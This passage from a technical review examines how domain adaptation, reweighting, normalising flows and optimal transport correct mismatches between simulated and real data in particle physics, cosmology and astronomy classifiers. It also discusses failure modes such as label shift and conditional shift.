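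| Transformer, nonlinear embedding | 0.765 | 0.878 | 0.934 | 0.668 | 0.691 | 0.697 |

With labelled target data, the networks reached 1.000 on the real spectra and 0.88 to 0.90 on the Geant4 mixtures. The better of the two methods closed 59% to 72% of the gap to these scores on the real spectra. On the mixtures, it closed at most 23%, and the convolutional network got worse. The adversarial method did better than MMD in eight of the ten comparisons in these two tests, although Lalor and colleagues call MMD the most consistent method.

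They attribute the weak result on the mixtures to conditional shift. The two simulated data sets were made with the same procedure for mixing isotopes and adding background, so they differ mainly in the spectrum that each isotope produces, which unlabelled data constrain least. Plots of the networks' features were misleading in both tests. On the mixtures, the two domains overlapped well after adaptation, although the score had barely improved. The plots for real spectra hardly changed, even though accuracy rose by 15 percentage points.

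The validation spectra kept their labels. If the team used these to tune the adaptation, someone with no labels at all might gain less.

Galaxy surveys pose a similar task, and here volunteers have labelled images by eye. *From Simulations to Surveys* (Brauer, Dash and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to sort galaxies into ellipticals, spirals and irregulars, using images of 3,232 galaxies from the TNG50 simulation, and adapted it to real images from SDSS. The best version penalised the distance between simulated and real features, with a weight learned during training. Accuracy on real galaxies rose from 46.8% to 87.3%, and the AUC of a classifier that distinguishes simulated from real data fell from 1.00 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

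Adaptation raised overall accuracy but made the network worse at recognising irregular galaxies. The network recognised 3 of 70 ellipticals before adaptation and all 70 afterwards, and the number of spirals it recognised rose from 213 to 374 out of 400. For irregular galaxies, the number fell from 24 to 4 out of 43. Spirals are so common that calling every galaxy a spiral would give an accuracy of 78%. The macro F1 score, which gives each class equal weight, rose from 0.298 to only 0.626. Brauer and colleagues also report the result from the best point in training, which nobody could identify without labels.

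Karlberg and colleagues faced the same difficulty with Higgs bosons that decay to two photons. Their network separates bosons made by vector boson fusion from those made by gluon fusion. The labelled events came from Pythia. In the target sample, which stood in for real data, Herwig simulated the parton shower and hadronisation for vector boson fusion. An error in the efficiency, the fraction of events that pass the network's cut, biases the measured rate. If 10% of gluon-fusion events and 57% of vector-boson-fusion events pass, physicists who assume 60% for vector boson fusion underestimate its rate by 6%.

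With real data, physicists could choose a trained network only by its efficiency on simulated events and the remaining MMD. The team chose the point in training with the highest efficiency on simulated events, and warned that the best choice depends on the network and its settings. In a later presentation, Karlberg and colleagues reported that the MMD penalty reduced the uncertainty on the measured rate for both a convolutional network and a transformer.

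### A parameter lost between TNG and SIMBA

A network can still give wrong answers after its features have been aligned across two domains. *Towards cosmological inference on unlabeled out-of-distribution HI observational data* (Andrianomena and Hassan, 2025) shows this for a network trained to estimate $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ from maps of neutral hydrogen in one CAMELS suite, then adapted to 12,000 unlabelled maps from another.

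One approach kept the original feature extractor fixed and trained a copy of it for the new maps, so that the copy's features would match the original's. The part that turns features into estimates stayed the same. One version matched the features using an adversary, and the other used optimal transport, which measures the smallest total distance that the points in one set must move to coincide with those in another.

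The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average, and negative for estimates worse than that.

| Adaptation | Parameter | Original suite | New suite, not adapted | New suite, adversary | New suite, optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMBA to TNG | $\Omega_m$ | 0.948 | −0.474 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| SIMBA to TNG | $\sigma_8$ | 0.720 | −2.481 | 0.735 | 0.394 |
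| TNG to SIMBA | $\Omega_m$ | 0.974 | −2.109 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| TNG to SIMBA | $\sigma_8$ | 0.884 | −2.112 | 0.205 | −0.215 |

Without adaptation, the networks failed on the other suite. Adaptation recovered $\Omega_m$ in both directions, even though it uses no labels from the new suite. But neither version of the method recovered $\sigma_8$ when adapting from TNG to SIMBA, although the two sets of features overlapped well. When Andrianomena and Hassan coloured the feature points by their true $\sigma_8$, the colours looked randomly scattered. Adaptation had matched the overall distribution of features, but had not placed maps with a given $\sigma_8$ in the right part of it.

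Andrianomena and Hassan suggest that SIMBA's maps are blurrier on the small scales that carry information about $\sigma_8$. This can't fully explain the poor $\sigma_8$ results, because a network trained on labelled SIMBA maps reached 0.720. More unlabelled data did not reliably help. Optimal transport gave 0.299 for $\sigma_8$ with 100 SIMBA maps and −0.215 with 12,000, both of which are poor.

The failure was detectable only by checking the estimates against the hidden labels. A real survey has no such labels, so astronomers would have seen two overlapping sets of features and no sign that one of the two estimates was almost worthless. The test was also easier than a real survey in one respect, because both simulation suites cover the same range of parameters, whereas all real maps come from a single universe with one value of $\Omega_m$ and one of $\sigma_8$.

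## When domain adaptation biases the measurement

Simulated and real events can differ because the simulation is wrong or because the true answers occur in different proportions (label shift). An adversary that compares the two samples as a whole responds to both kinds of difference, so training against it suppresses both. Researchers often want to measure those proportions. A cosmic-ray observatory counts how many showers arrive at each energy, a galaxy survey counts how many galaxies lie at each distance, and a Higgs analysis estimates what share of the events is signal. Adaptation can bias such results towards the proportions used in the simulation.

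### Why the true answers have to match

Suppose that the simulation is perfect except for the share of signal events, which is $\pi_S$ in the simulation and $\pi_T$ in real data. For any features $z$ that a network computes, the densities in the two domains differ by

$$p_S(z)-p_T(z) = (\pi_S-\pi_T)\,\bigl[p(z|1)-p(z|0)\bigr].$$

If simulation and real data contain different shares of signal and background, features that separate signal from background cannot have the same distribution in both domains overall and also within each class. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) likewise finds that these two kinds of invariance cannot both hold under label shift.

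If training makes the features match anyway, the network labels the same fraction $q$ of events as signal in both domains, so it must misclassify some events. If half the simulated events but only 5% of the real ones are signal, its error rate is at least $|0.5-q|$ on simulated events and at least $|q-0.05|$ on real ones. The two rates sum to at least 45%, however powerful the network is.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general lower bound of this kind for two classes. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number of classes. Let $D_Y$ be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions of the two domains (it is zero if they are identical), and $D_Z$ the same quantity for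 the features. If $D_Y \ge D_Z$, the error rates satisfy

$$R_S+R_T \;\ge\; \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{D_Y}-\sqrt{D_Z}\right)^2.$$

Better alignment makes $D_Z$ smaller and so raises the minimum error.

Equal proportions are necessary but not sufficient for safe alignment, as the reversed feature in the two-feature example showed. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one simple rule classifies every event in both domains correctly, yet a network can align the samples by mapping the simulated signal exactly onto the real background.

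Tachet des Combes and colleagues measured how much label shift hurts adaptation when a network learns to recognise objects from synthetic images and is tested on real ones. An ordinary adversary raised the accuracy from 48.4% to 61.9%, but only from 49.0% to 52.9% when the team removed 70% of the images from half of the synthetic classes. The effect was milder in the collider test by Clavijo and colleagues. With 5% signal in the source domain, changing the signal-to-background ratio in the target by a factor of two biased the AUC by only 1.4%, probably because such a change affects just a few percent of all events.

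### An artificial air-shower detector

Kharuk studied the problem with a toy detector in which each kind of mismatch can occur separately or together with others. Nine stations form a square grid, 1,500 metres apart. Each shower has an energy between 1 and 10 EeV (1 EeV is $10^{18}$ electronvolts), and the network estimates the base-10 logarithm $E$ of this energy, which runs from 0 to 1. A station at distance $r$ from the shower's axis records a total signal of

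$$S = 100\cdot 10^{E}\left(\frac{r}{800\ \text{m}}\right)^{-\beta},$$

with $\beta=3$ in the simulation. The signal arrives as a pulse spread over 64 time bins, with some added noise. A small convolutional network compresses each pulse to six numbers. A transformer then combines the nine stations into 32 features, from which the network estimates the energy. The adversary receives the same 32 features through a gradient reversal layer.

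The benchmark uses three samples:

- The training sample contains 40,000 labelled simulated showers, spread evenly over the energy range.
- The target sample contains 30,000 unlabelled showers that stand in for real data. Their spectrum, the distribution of their energies, has a single peak and a mean $E$ of 0.286.
- The adaptation sample contains another 30,000 simulated showers, whose spectrum is the physicists' best guess at the real one. The adversary compares only this sample with the target.

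As at Carpet-3, the separate adaptation sample keeps the adversary from being trained on the unrealistic spectrum of the training sample. The spectrum guessed for the adaptation sample still has to be close to the real one.

Kharuk measures the error of the estimated spectrum with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift in the estimated energies that would reproduce the true spectrum. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to about 2.3% in energy. With a perfect simulation, the distance is 0.003. The table gives averages over five trainings.

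| Mismatch | No adaptation | Ordinary adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Shower physics | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy spectrum | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Shower physics and energy spectrum | 0.143 | 0.14 at best |

### Where adaptation works

In the first test, the real pulses have a sharper peak than the simulated ones but the same total signal. A network trained only on simulation can estimate the energy from the height or width of the pulse, which gives wrong estimates on real data. Pulse shape is the only difference between the domains, so the adversary discourages the network from using it, and the network can still use the total signal. This worked for adaptation strengths $\lambda$ between 0.005 and 0.05.

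Wrong shower physics is harder to correct because it changes how the signal depends on the energy. In this test, the real showers have $\beta = 3+0.5E$, so their signal falls off more steeply with distance than in the simulation, especially at high energies. For a 10 EeV shower, the simulation predicts a signal of 125 at a station 1,600 metres from the shower axis, but the real signal is 88. In the simulation, a signal of 88 at that distance would come from a shower of about 7 EeV, so a network that relies on this station alone underestimates the energy by 29%.

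A second station, at 800 metres, resolves the ambiguity. The signal there is 1,000 whatever the value of $\beta$, and the ratio of 1,000 to 88 gives a $\beta$ of 3.5. The signals from the nine stations are therefore enough to determine both the slope and the energy. The adversary penalises the simpler estimate, which assumes $\beta=3$, because its results differ between the domains. Without adaptation, the estimated $E$ rose by only 0.49 on average when the true $E$ rose by 1, and adaptation increased this to 0.97.

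Adaptation also worked when both the pulse shape and the shower physics were wrong, with a spectrum error of 0.009, if the adaptation sample had the correct spectrum. A second adversary that processed each station's pulse separately did not help. It cannot relate a weak signal to the station's distance from the axis, so it cannot distinguish a steeper fall-off from a lower-energy shower.

### How the labelled events lose their hold

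If simulated and real data differ only in their energy spectrum, the network needs no adaptation. Real showers look exactly like simulated showers of the same energy, and the ordinary network reaches the minimum error of 0.003. In Kharuk's test, the guessed spectrum had a mean of 0.40 instead of 0.286. The adversary then used the energy itself to distinguish the domains, and the estimated spectrum moved towards the guess.

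The labelled events limited the increase in error to a factor of three. A real and a simulated shower of the same energy produce the same features here, so the network cannot shift its estimate for one without shifting it for the other. Such a shift makes the estimates for the labelled showers wrong, which raises the regression loss. The adversary outweighed this loss only when $\lambda$ reached 0.15, and the estimates then lost any relation to the true energies.

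This protection disappears when the simulated shower physics is also wrong. Real showers then have combinations of signals that do not occur in the labelled sample. The network can shift its energy estimates for these showers toward the guessed spectrum while its estimates for the labelled showers stay correct. The regression loss does not rise, so nothing in the training prevents the bias.

With both mismatches present, the error at the best adaptation strength was about 0.14, as large as without adaptation, but its direction changed. The unadapted network compressed the spectrum towards low energies, with its estimate rising by 0.49 for each unit of true $E$, while the adapted network stretched the spectrum, with its estimate rising by 1.22. A physicist comparing the two results would see a large change and might mistake it for a successful correction.

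### Reweighting the adaptation sample

If physicists knew the true spectrum, they could weight the simulated showers in the adaptation sample to match it, and the adversary would detect only differences caused by errors in the simulated physics. For classification, Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the weights from the classifier's own output. Suppose half the simulated events are signal, the classifier labels 90% of each class correctly, and it labels 14% of the real events as signal. If its error rates are the same on real data, the true signal share $\pi$ satisfies $0.9\pi+0.1(1-\pi)=0.14$, which gives 5%. Simulated signal events then get a weight of 0.1 and background events a weight of 1.9.

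The error rates are the same only if adaptation has already removed the conditional shift, so the method updates the weights throughout training, with no guarantee that they converge to the correct values. In the test with the reduced synthetic classes, the estimated weights raised accuracy from 52.9% to 60.2%, close to the 62.1% reached with the true weights.

Kharuk extends this idea to a continuous quantity and calls the method adaptive domain adaptation. It works as follows:

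1. Give every shower in the adaptation sample a weight of 1.
2. Train the network for one pass through the data. The regression loss uses the labelled showers, and the adversary compares the weighted adaptation sample with the real showers.
3. Estimate the energies of both unlabelled samples with the current network and sort them into ten bins.
4. For each bin $b$, divide the fraction of real showers by the fraction of simulated ones, $\tilde w_b = \hat p_{\text{real}}(b)/\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b)$, and limit the result to the range from 0.01 to 30.
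5. Set the new weight to $0.3\,\tilde w_b$ plus 0.7 times the old weight, which dampens oscillations, and return to step 2.

If a bin contains 10% of the real showers but 20% of the simulated ones, the ratio is 0.5, and the weight falls from 1 to 0.85 after the first pass.

Kharuk tested the method with wrong shower physics and a wrong spectrum, for three energy dependences of $\beta$. When the mean of the guessed spectrum was too high by 0.3, a factor of two in energy, the ordinary adversary gave errors of 0.09 to 0.29, and reweighting reduced them to 0.03 to 0.09. But when the guess was correct, the ordinary adversary did better, with errors of 0.008 to 0.030, compared with about 0.05 with reweighting. The weights are unnecessary in that case, and their fluctuations disturb the training.

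The weights also depend on the estimates that the method is supposed to correct. If the network overestimates the energies of real showers, high-energy simulated showers get too much weight, which reinforces the overestimate. This happened when the real signal fell off less steeply than in the simulation, and the error grew from 0.05 to 0.09 as the guessed spectrum got worse. When the network underestimated the energies, the two effects partly cancelled.

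Reweighting can be worse than no adaptation. With a wrong pulse shape and a wrong spectrum, the unadapted network had an error of 0.057. Reweighting lowered the error to about 0.01 when the guessed spectrum was nearly right. But when its mean was off by 0.3, reweighting and another method, staged adaptation, gave errors of 0.10 to 0.23.

Staged adaptation first trains the part of the network that processes single pulses, using an adversary but no energy labels. It then freezes this part and trains the rest to estimate the energy. A wrong guess of the spectrum biases the first stage, but physicists can repeat the procedure with the estimated spectrum as the new guess. After one or two repetitions, the error was about 0.01, even when the initial guess was off by 0.31. Staged adaptation works only if the mismatch is confined to single pulses.

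When all three mismatches were present, Kharuk repeated the reweighting method in the same way. In the hardest case, the first round gave an error of 0.113, worse than the 0.07 or so without adaptation, and further rounds reduced it to 0.045. In an easier case, repeating the method raised the error slightly, from 0.055 to 0.062. The estimated spectrum hardly changed between rounds in the easier case but changed a lot in the harder one, so physicists could tell the two cases apart without labels.

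### Deciding without labels

In a real experiment, researchers can't compute these errors because they don't know the true spectrum. They can't use the adversary's loss instead, because in Kharuk's tests it settled at the value expected from random guessing whether adaptation had succeeded or failed.

A new classifier trained on the finished features is also an unreliable test of whether adaptation succeeded. When the simulation had the wrong shower physics, such a classifier separated simulated from real showers with 83% accuracy before adaptation and 94% after successful adaptation. The accuracy rose because the network has to measure the slope to correct for it, and the slope identifies the domain. The features therefore still depended on the domain, even though the energy estimates had become nearly independent of it.

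Kharuk decides whether to adapt by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an event and then reconstructs it, on simulated showers only. If each real shower resembles a simulated one of some energy, the autoencoder reconstructs both sets equally well, even if their energy spectra differ. The ratio of its error on real showers to its error on simulated ones was 1.0 when only the spectrum differed, and about 20 when the pulse shape or shower physics was wrong. A ratio below a threshold set between these values indicates that only the spectrum differs, in which case adaptation does only harm.

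But the autoencoder test cannot detect a difference that looks like a change in energy. Suppose that real showers produce 10% more signal than simulated ones at every distance. Each real shower then looks exactly like a simulated shower with 10% more energy. The ratio would stay close to 1, although every estimated energy would be 10% too high. Reweighting would not help, because it would adjust the spectrum to account for the difference. Physicists need an independent energy calibration to find such an error.

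If the test shows that adaptation is needed, physicists still have to choose its strength, $\lambda$. For each value of $\lambda$, Kharuk trains several networks with different random starting weights. Kharuk first discards any value for which more than 30% of the networks have an error on labelled simulated showers over three times that of the unadapted network, then compares the spectra that the remaining networks estimate for the real data and looks for the value of $\lambda$ at which these spectra agree best.

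Choosing the $\lambda$ with the best overall agreement would be misleading, because networks with almost no adaptation all make nearly the same error. As $\lambda$ increases, the estimates first scatter, then agree again, and finally scatter again as training becomes unstable. The rule selects the second region of agreement. In a comparison of four criteria, the spread of the estimates across networks ranked the settings in exactly the same order as the true error. Another criterion, the stability of a single network when the input changes slightly, tended to rank them in reverse, because a network can give stable but wrong estimates.

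In every case Kharuk studied, the rule picked a setting whose error was within 25% of the lowest the method could reach. But that lowest error can be large. With wrong physics and a wrong spectrum, the ordinary adversary had an error of 0.14 at its best setting, and agreement between trainings would not have revealed this. The rule helps choose the strength of a method but does not show that the method is suitable.

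Clavijo and colleagues choose the adaptation strength that makes the score distributions of the two domains most similar. Under label shift, this rule favours the settings that distort the result most, so it depends on a good estimate of the signal share. They tried to remove this dependence by balancing the classes with the network's own guesses for the unlabelled events, but the guesses were so unreliable that the gap between the domains returned to its size without adaptation. Kharuk's attempt to match the features separately in each bin of estimated energy failed in a similar way. A biased network puts real showers into the wrong bins, and training then aligns them with simulated showers of a different energy.

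The benchmark shows how these failures arise, but its numbers do not apply to a real observatory. In the benchmark, every station records every shower, so no trigger favours high energies. All tests use the same true spectrum, which covers only a factor of ten in energy. Real cosmic-ray spectra fall steeply, so the highest bins would contain few showers and their weights would be noisy. Kharuk also developed and tested the selection rule on the same toy detector.

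### Matching the samples at Baikal-GVD

Physicists deal with this problem at Baikal-GVD, a neutrino telescope in Lake Baikal whose optical modules record the light that fast charged particles produce in the water. For each neutrino, the telescope records one million to ten million events from muons that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. These muons come from above, whereas physicists identify neutrinos mainly by the upward-moving particles they produce after crossing the Earth. In *From raw data to neutrino candidates*, Matseiko, Plotnikov and Kharuk (2026) trained three networks to reject muon events quickly, remove noise and select neutrinos.

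For adaptation, the team compared real data with an equal mixture of simulated muon and neutrino events. Nearly all the real events come from above, so an adversary could use direction to tell real events from simulated ones. Training against the adversary could then make the network ignore direction, which is the best evidence for a neutrino. To prevent this, the team turned each event in both samples upside down with a probability of one half. The proportions of muons and neutrinos still differ greatly between the samples, so the adversary could use any other feature that separates muons from neutrinos.

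Many real events contain only the natural glow of the water, which has no counterpart in the simulated muon sample. Matseiko and colleagues therefore applied quality cuts before comparing the scores. Adaptation reduced the Wasserstein distance between the score distributions of real events and simulated muons from 0.019 to 0.008 for the noise filter, and from 0.0013 to 0.0009 for the first network, where the mismatch was already small.

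These numbers do not show whether the networks still recognise real neutrinos. To check this, the team ran the first network on 125 neutrino candidates that the standard analysis had found, and all of them scored well above the threshold. These candidates may be easier to recognise than the events the standard analysis misses.

After adaptation, the network that selects neutrinos still scored more real events above 0.8 than the muon simulation predicted. The comparison used only about 15,000 real events, far too few to expect even one neutrino. Some of the excess came from spurious late pulses after large signals, which the simulation does not fully reproduce. Adaptation had improved the agreement for typical events but not for the rare ones that look most like neutrinos.

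### Could adaptation hide a discovery?

A new particle would make real data differ from a simulation of known processes, just as a flaw in the simulation would. If physicists use adversarial training to adapt a network on the data they want to search, the training may therefore suppress the features that reveal the particle.

This effect grows with the fraction of real events that are signal. If that fraction is $f$ and the adversary can recognise all of the signal, hiding it completely raises the adversary's loss by about $0.35f$. For a signal fraction of 0.1% and an adaptation strength of 30, this lowers the combined loss by about 0.01. When the network also trains on labelled simulations of the signal, losing the features that identify it raises the classification loss, which counteracts the effect. A search for unknown particles has no such classification loss.

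CMS avoids the problem by adapting on control regions. *A deep neural network to search for new long-lived particles* describes a search in events without electrons or muons, while the adversary trains on events with exactly one muon, where the new particles should be very rare. Without adaptation, the real and simulated counts in some score ranges differed by up to 50%. Adaptation reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the score distributions by a factor of ten. CMS confirmed the improvement on events with two muons, which were not used in training. DeepTau's control region serves the same purpose but is rich in a known particle, the tau.

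*Search for long-lived heavy neutral leptons* (2023) used the technique in a full search for hypothetical heavy relatives of the neutrino. In one example, a cut on the adapted score reduced the background by a factor of about 3,000 while keeping 10% of the signal in one type of event, and by a factor of about 800 while keeping 17% in another.

Control regions without signal cannot show whether the network recognises the new particle as well in real data as in simulation. In the study of long-lived particles, CMS therefore included an unknown scale factor for the signal efficiency in the final fit. Event counts for different numbers of tagged jets help separate this factor from the particle's production rate. In a test with an expected data set and a signal at the limit of what the search could exclude, the fit restricted the factor to values above 0.6 for one model and above 0.3 for another,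 at 68% confidence.

New particles might also appear in the control region. *Learning New Physics from an Imperfect Machine* (2021) examines this problem for a different method, which uses a network to detect any deviation between real data and a reference sample. If the reference comes from a contaminated control region, the method can still find a deviation, although physicists may misinterpret it. The method loses all sensitivity only if the new particles change the control region and the search data in exactly the same way. Domain adaptation has a similar risk, because training an adversary on a contaminated control region could make the network ignore the signal.

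Astronomers often have no control region that excludes unknown objects. *DeepAstroUDA* (2023) presents a galaxy classification method designed to recognise unknown kinds of objects in the real data, group them into a new class and leave them out of the alignment. This can protect objects that clearly differ from every known class, but a faint signal that resembles an ordinary simulation error would be much harder to single out.

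Adaptation can also support a search for unknown particles when it is used for something other than aligning simulation with data. Physicists often look for a new particle as a bump in the distribution of a mass, and estimate the background from the masses on either side. If a network's anomaly score depends on the mass, a cut on the score can distort the background and make this estimate wrong. *Domain Adaptation Against Background Sculpting* (Wiebusch, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) used domain adaptation to make the score independent of the mass. On a public benchmark, this reduced the distortion and restored sensitivity that two search methods had lost because their input features were correlated with the mass.

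## Correcting the simulation, or learning from real data

Invariance training and domain adaptation change the training objective. Researchers can change the data instead, either by correcting simulated events until they match real ones or by training on real events directly. Both approaches need real events that researchers already know something about, such as a pure control region, two samples with different compositions, or a few labelled examples.

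### Measuring a scale factor with tag-and-probe

A scale factor leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects only the predicted counts. To measure one, physicists need real particles that they can identify without using the classifier under test. The tag-and-probe method finds them in decays to two particles of the same kind. *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) applies it to Z bosons that decay to an electron and a positron. One particle, the tag, must pass strict cuts, and the other, the probe, only looser ones. If the pair's mass is between 80 and 100 GeV, close to the Z boson's 91 GeV, the probe is almost certainly an electron or positron too. In the CMS sample, other processes contribute about 0.1% of the probes.

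The efficiency is the fraction of probes that pass the classifier's cut. In an invented example with more background, 8,200 of 10,000 real probes pass, but about 200 of the probes are jets, 40 of which pass. The efficiency in real data is then $(8200-40)/(10000-200)$, or 83.3%. If 86.0% of simulated electrons pass, the scale factor is 0.968. Without subtracting the jets, it would be 0.953.

This factor corrects the number of electrons above the cut but not the distribution of their scores. Suppose the cut is at 0.5 and the scores are distributed as follows, in percent of all electrons.

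| Score | Simulated | Simulated, with scale factor | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 43.3 |
| Above 0.9 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Total above 0.5 | 86.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The total is now right, but the simulation still predicts too many electrons with scores above 0.9. An analysis that cuts at 0.9 needs its own scale factor of 0.80, and an analysis that feeds the score into another classifier needs the whole score distribution to be right.

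ATLAS has the same problem with its jet taggers. According to *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps*, a new cut or a new way of combining the tagger's outputs requires a new set of scale factors. ATLAS has measured these factors for up to five ranges of the score, but much finer divisions would leave too few events in each range. Dividing 13 features into ten ranges each would give $10^{13}$ cells, far more than the roughly 10 million real probes CMS has.

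Physicists also have to repeat the measurement when the classifier, the simulation or the detector's performance changes. Domain adaptation does not remove the need for measurement, and *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* still includes measured corrections for DeepTau. A scale factor may also not apply to other kinds of events. Electrons from Z decays usually have little activity around them, so a scale factor measured with them may be wrong for electrons in events with many jets.

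### Weighting simulated events with a classifier

A classifier can replace the list of scale factors with a separate weight for each simulated event. CMS trains one to separate real probes from simulated ones. Let $f(x)$ be its output, with 1 for real and 0 for simulated. If the two samples have equal total weight, the output of an ideal classifier gives their density ratio, just as it does for signal and background. This ratio is the weight CMS needs:

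$$w(x) = \frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}.$$

An event with $f=0.6$ gets a weight of 1.5. For any quantity $O(x)$, the weighted simulation then gives the same average as the real data,

$$\int p_{\text{sim}}(x)\,w(x)\,O(x)\,dx = \int p_{\text{data}}(x)\,O(x)\,dx,$$

so ideal weights correct all the histograms and correlations at once, including the distribution of any score calculated from $x$.

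CMS wants to correct how an electron with a given momentum looks in the calorimeter, but not how many electrons have that momentum. (Kharuk's adaptive weights do the opposite and correct the energy spectrum.) It therefore divides the features into two groups. The group $x_k$ contains the electron's momentum, its two direction angles and the general level of energy in the event, which rises with the number of simultaneous collisions. The group $x_s$ describes the shape of the particle shower and the activity around it. One classifier uses only $x_k$, and its weights make the simulated distribution of $x_k$ match the real one. CMS then trains another classifier on the weighted simulation, using both groups. Because $x_k$ now has the same distribution in both samples, its density cancels and the new weight is

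$$w(x_s,x_k) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x_s|x_k)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x_s|x_k)}.$$

Physicists apply only this second weight to other samples, such as simulated Higgs events, whose particles have different momenta. CMS added a term to the loss that penalizes distortions of the $x_k$ distributions, but the weights still distort them by a few percent.

Large corrections also reduce the effective sample size, as they do when physicists make simulation variants by weighting. In the two-feature example with $b=1$, the weights have to move the mean of the signal's second feature from 2 to 1, which cuts the effective sample size to 37% of the original. CMS left two variables out of the weighting because their simulated distributions differed so much from the real ones. Both variables describe energy in the hadron calorimeter, which lies behind the part of the detector that measures electrons and photons.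 Leaving them out did little harm because the particle classifier hardly uses them.

### Moving simulated events with a normalising flow

CMS's other method changes the features of simulated events and leaves their weights alone. It uses a normalising flow, here an invertible network that turns the 15 features in $x_s$ into 15 numbers with a simple distribution, such as independent normal ones. An extra input tells the network whether an event is real or simulated, so it learns a separate map for each, $g_{\text{data}}$ and $g_{\text{sim}}$. To correct a simulated event, CMS applies the map for simulation, switches the extra input to "real" and runs the network backwards:

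$$\tilde x_s = g_{\text{data}}^{-1}\bigl(g_{\text{sim}}(x_s)\bigr).$$

With one feature, this moves an event at the 30th percentile of the simulated distribution to the 30th percentile of the real one. In the two-feature example, the flow would subtract 1 from the second feature of every signal event, without reducing the effective sample size.

CMS tested both methods on probes held out from training, comparing the distributions of the particle classifier's score in simulation and real data. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, multiplied by 100, and $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom, which should be close to 1 if only statistical fluctuations remain. The barrel is the central part of the calorimeter, and the endcaps close it off at either end.

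| Region | Distance before | Distance, weights | Distance, flow | $\chi^2$ before | $\chi^2$, weights | $\chi^2$, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrel | 8.9 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 284 | 9.1 | 13 |
| Endcap, positive side | 10 | 0.22 | 1.4 | 94 | 0.48 | 7.0 |
| Endcap, negative side | 9.1 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 81 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

The distance fell by a factor of 7 to 45. It compares the methods more fairly than $\chi^2$ does, because unequal weights increase the simulation's statistical uncertainty, which lowers $\chi^2$. By this measure, the flow did slightly better in the barrel and the weights did better in the endcaps. Both methods also brought the correlations between features closer to those in real data, reducing the summed differences by factors of 1.9 to 3.6. But the remaining differences in the barrel are still much larger than statistical fluctuations. CMS recommends that analyses sensitive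 to these differences include a systematic uncertainty for them. It also still calls for scale factors for any cut on the corrected features, although these should now be closer to 1.

The choice between the methods also depends on the analysis. The flow corrected the two hadron-calorimeter variables that were unsuitable for weighting. However, it can move events across a cut, so physicists have to apply it before selecting events. They can add weights afterwards. A flow can also produce impossible values. For example, one variable is always either zero or above a threshold, but the flow gave 0.015% of events a value in between.

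Both methods correct the predictions of a classifier that CMS had already trained on simulation. Physicists could also retrain the classifier on corrected events. In the two-feature example with $b=1$, retraining would raise the accuracy from 91.0% to 92.1% if they corrected both signal and background.

### From electrons to photons, and from signal to background

The test probes came from the same kind of Z decays as the training probes, so the table does not show whether the corrections work for other particles. *Measurements of inclusive and differential Higgs boson production cross sections* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) applies a flow correction learned from electrons to simulated photons from Higgs decays, including the estimated energy resolution of each photon. Electrons and photons produce similar showers in the calorimeter, but an electron also leaves a track and can radiate energy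 before reaching the calorimeter. The correction is right for photons only if the simulation makes the same errors for both particles.

Applying a correction learned from signal to background can be much worse. In the two-feature example with $b=1$, a flow trained on a control region that contains only signal learns to subtract 1 from the second feature. The simulated background has mean −2 in that feature and should move up to −1, but this correction moves it down to −3. Out of 10,000 background events, 899 actually pass the classifier's cut, while the uncorrected simulation predicts 127 and the "corrected" one predicts 9. Similarly, electron probes provide little information about the background that the CMS classifier is meant to reject, such as pairs of photons from the decays of particles inside jets.

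If a control region contains several classes in the wrong proportions, the correction will also adjust for that label shift. CMS could ignore this problem because its electron sample is so pure, and it leaves methods for less pure samples to future work.

CMS warns that a correction is strictly valid only for the event generator and settings used to derive it. A different generator may, for example, simulate more radiation around the electron. A new simulation or a change in the detector therefore requires new training, which takes fairly little computing time. The flow took about an hour to train on one graphics processor, and the main weighting classifier took 6 to 10 hours for each detector region. A new particle classifier that uses the same features needs no new correction, because its inputs are already corrected.

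The size of the corrections can also help physicists improve the simulation. In this case, the corrections helped CMS discover that it had simulated the hadron calorimeter's noise thresholds wrongly, and CMS fixed the error in the next version of the simulation.

### Optimal transport at ATLAS

ATLAS corrects a network's outputs instead of its inputs. DL1r, a tagger from the LHC's previous running period, estimates the probabilities $p_b$, $p_c$ and $p_u$ that a jet is a b-jet, a charm jet or a light jet. ATLAS looked for a map $T$ that moves these outputs for simulated b-jets so that their distribution matches real b-jets at each jet momentum. Many maps would do this. ATLAS chose the one that moves the jets least, by minimising

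$$\bigl\langle \lVert q - T(q)\rVert^2 \bigr\rangle,\qquad q_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

ATLAS made this choice because physicists have already tuned the simulation to many earlier measurements, so a correction should change it as little as possible. The best map for this squared distance is unique and is the gradient of a convex function. ATLAS represents that function with a network that can only produce convex functions.

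The real b-jets come from the same kind of top-quark events used for GN2's scale factors. Some jets in those events are not b-jets. ATLAS first corrected the simulation of these other jets with a map learned from events with a Z boson, then left them in while it fitted the map for b-jets. In parts of the Z sample, the simulation predicted more b-jets than the total number of jets observed, so no map for the other jets could have matched the data. ATLAS assumed that all jets in those parts were b-jets. It counted the full effect of correcting the non-b-jets as a systematic uncertainty.

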